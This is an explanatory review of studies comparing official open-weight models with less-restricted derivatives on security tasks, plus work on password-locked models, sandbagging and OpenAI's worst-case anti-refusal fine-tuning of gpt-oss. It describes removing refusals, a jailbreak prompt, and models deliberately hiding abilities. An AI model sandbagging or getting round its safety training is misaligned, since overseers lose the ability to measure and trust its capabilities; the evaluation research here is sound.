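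### Less-restricted derivatives as security agents

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four open-weight models with less-restricted derivatives made by third parties. All the agents used the same scaffold, tools and budgets on 30 small security tasks with known flaws. They worked in an isolated workspace where the work was authorised.

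The tasks came in five kinds, with six of each: locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, producing a PoC, confirming that a patch works, and writing a report on how to fix a flaw. Each version of a model attempted every task five times. Gemma 31B also ran with two extra prompts, for a total of 1,500 traces (full records of a run). Another 800 traces covered two control sets unrelated to security: 12 everyday coding tasks, such as working out why a test fails, and eight standard programming exercises.

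Each cell gives the success rate of the official model, then that of the derivative:

| Model | Security | Everyday coding | Standard exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 0% → 40.0% | 0% → 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% → 10.7% | 0% → 51.7% | 0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 0% → 0% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0% | 1.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

David and Gervais found no refusals in any of the 600 security runs with Gemma 31B, under any prompt, so refusals can't explain why the official model did so much worse than the derivative. The security results for the two Gemma models are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02 for the larger model and 0.03 for the smaller, counting by task), which makes them easy to mistake for proof that safety training was holding the models back.

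The coding controls support the same conclusion. The Gemma 31B derivative led by 13.3 points on security and by 40 points on everyday coding, where there was nothing to refuse. If refusals had caused the security gap, the coding gap should have been small or absent. The controls are small, and the difference on the eight standard exercises could be due to chance when counted by task (p = 0.25). Still, these results don't suggest that the derivative had an advantage specific to security.

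The official Gemma 31B failed all 100 control runs. A model of its size should be able to repair some short programs, so the failures probably came from trouble with the scaffold.

### The strict controller and the authorisation prompt

David and Gervais tested part of that explanation by changing the controller, the program in the scaffold that carries out the agent's commands. A strict controller accepted only commands in exactly the right format. On ten of the tasks, the official Gemma 31B lost all 50 of its runs to tool errors, while the derivative lost one and solved five. In earlier trials, the official models had mostly kept listing the same files or sent malformed commands. Anyone who saw only the score of zero could easily have mistaken it for a safety refusal.

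The main experiment used a more forgiving controller, which listed the files at the start and corrected a few common mistakes. With it, the official model made no tool errors on the same ten tasks but still solved none of them, while the derivative's successes rose from five to ten. The interface therefore greatly affected the scores, but it wasn't the only difference between the two models.

In the traces for one task, the official model read the right file and wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function, while the derivative named the right one. Across all the security tasks, the derivative's final answers mentioned the relevant part of the code 81% of the time, compared with 41% for the official model's. This remaining difference looks like one of accuracy rather than willingness, although the traces can't show what caused it.

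Telling the official Gemma 31B that the work was local, authorised and defensive didn't help. It succeeded in none of its 150 runs with this prompt, compared with one without it. Three other wordings produced no successes on the ten-task subset, and a jailbreak prompt produced one in 150 runs on the full set. These results make sense if the model wasn't refusing without the prompts.

### What the other models add

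The Qwen derivative succeeded three times and the official model eight, but such a small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The Llama derivative solved nothing and failed to use the tools properly in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official model, so it was too damaged for its attack score to mean much. An evaluator who tested only one model family would have concluded that removing restrictions helps if that family was Gemma, or hurts if it was Llama.

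David and Gervais set four conditions for saying that safety training specifically weakens security work:

- The derivative succeeds more often than the official model.
- The official model refuses more, or leaves out more of the security work.
- The losses occur at steps that the security work requires, and don't come only from general trouble with planning or tools.
- Ordinary coding shows no comparable gap.

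The Gemma pairs meet the first condition and clearly fail the last. These conditions would be useful for any study of derivatives, because a higher score satisfies only one of them. The second and third depend on people or models labelling the traces reliably. Two language-model reviewers relabelled 120 traces without seeing the original labels. They always agreed with each other about refusals, but their reasons for failure matched the original labels in only 37% and 47% of cases.

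The study wasn't designed to compare attack with defence, but its results allow a rough comparison. If we count PoCs as attack and the other four kinds of task as defence, the official Gemma 31B solved 0% of attack runs and about 1% of defence runs, while the derivative solved 0% and 17.5%. The gap grew from about 1 percentage point to 17.5, although removing refusals of attack tasks should have narrowed it. No model solved any PoC tasks, so they were too hard to show an effect on attack. The results are a reason for caution about derivatives, but they don't show that refusals have little effect on stronger models.

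### Recovering ability that is known to be there

Nobody knows how much attack skill fine-tuning should recover from an ordinary model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password showed what the model could do, and they tried to reach that score without the password.

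Fine-tuning on a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

One example can't teach a model to program, so a large jump in its score after fine-tuning on one example is good evidence that it already had the ability. To tell whether fine-tuning is recovering an ability or teaching it, evaluators could fine-tune on one example, then a few, then many, and plot the scores. An early jump would suggest recovery. A slow climb would suggest learning, though the multiple-choice results show that recovery can be slow too.

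The quality of the examples also mattered. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than its teacher but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples it saw. This is a problem when testing frontier models' attack skills, because they may be able to write exploits that no available teacher can demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning can work without examples as long as there is a way to recognise success, which exploit checkers provide. It recovered most of the hidden ability in code, but did much worse in maths when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A model that refuses every attack task would cause the same problem.

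Some locks are harder to undo than others. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models trained from scratch with the lock needed two to four times as much data to recover as those locked afterwards. Later studies of sandbagging give mixed results. Taylor and colleagues restored their sandbagging models with a single example, but it had to come from the test task. Examples from tasks on which the models weren't sandbagging didn't work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports newer test models that withhold software flaws and partly resist recovery by fine-tuning.

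Fine-tuning a model on examples of the attack task itself is the most reliable way to recover hidden attack skill, but it is also the most likely to teach the model skill it didn't already have.

### OpenAI's worst-case training

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they describe training one version only to stop refusing. For the worst case, they also trained models on biology or hacking tasks. The version trained only to stop refusing is the closest to a fair test of existing ability.

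OpenAI's training against refusals brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. Only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests had many refusals. The released model scored zero on that test because it refused, while the fully trained model exceeded the expert score of about 20%. The fully trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

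Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, and some of it to greater skill in biology. Comparing the worst-case score with the original score therefore overstates how much refusals alone had lowered the original.

Hacking skill barely changed. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking-contest challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, every model scored zero on simulated networks that required a series of attacks. Further attempts, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points.

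Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. The model had already been trained extensively in those skills. Current models are much better agents, so security training might help them more. The small gain for gpt-oss shouldn't be used to predict how much they would gain.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these tests and concluded that, even after the extra training, the model did not reach the "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Training for attack alone was reasonable for that decision. But OpenAI didn't train the model to patch flaws or test how well it could, so the study can't show whether training would have improved attack or defence more.

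The researchers acknowledge a similar imbalance between models. They gave gpt-oss the extra training but tested rival open-weight models without it, so the results underestimate what an attacker could do with the rivals.

### Equal training on both sides

Training only on attack tasks can replace a false advantage for defence with a false advantage for attack. In this invented example, the model's true ability is 60 on both sides, and removing refusals costs it 5% of its general skill:

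| Version | Attack | Defence | Ordinary coding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 36 | 60 | 80 | +24 |
| Refusals removed | 57 | 57 | 76 | 0 |
| Also trained on attack | 72 | 57 | 76 | −15 |
| Trained on both sides | 72 | 72 | 76 | 0 |

Removing refusals lowers the defence and coding scores by the same proportion, which suggests a general loss of ability. The attack training then adds 15 points to the attack score only. The coding score doesn't change, so the control task doesn't show that the comparison has become unfair. In practice, learning to exploit flaws might also help a model find and repair them, so the bias towards attack could be smaller. Testing defence after the attack training would show how much of the gain carries over.

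A fair design would give attack and defence the same number of training examples, of similar quality, with the same computing budget and tools. Training on good exploits but mediocre patches would favour attack, because poor examples recover less ability, as Greenblatt and colleagues found. The tests should use flaws that appeared in neither set of training examples, or the evaluator may measure memory instead of skill. Running ordinary coding tasks at every stage would reveal any general damage to the model.

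Equal training effort may improve attack and defence by different amounts. If the two scores start level and the same training adds 15 points to attack and 5 to defence, attack then leads by 10 points. That lead may reflect how easily the model learns each skill, but it doesn't measure what the model could do before training. Someone deciding whether to release open weights may care more about the trained scores, because attackers can train the model too. The version with refusals removed and no task training is a better guide to how much of a deployed model's gap comes from refusals, provided its coding score has held up.
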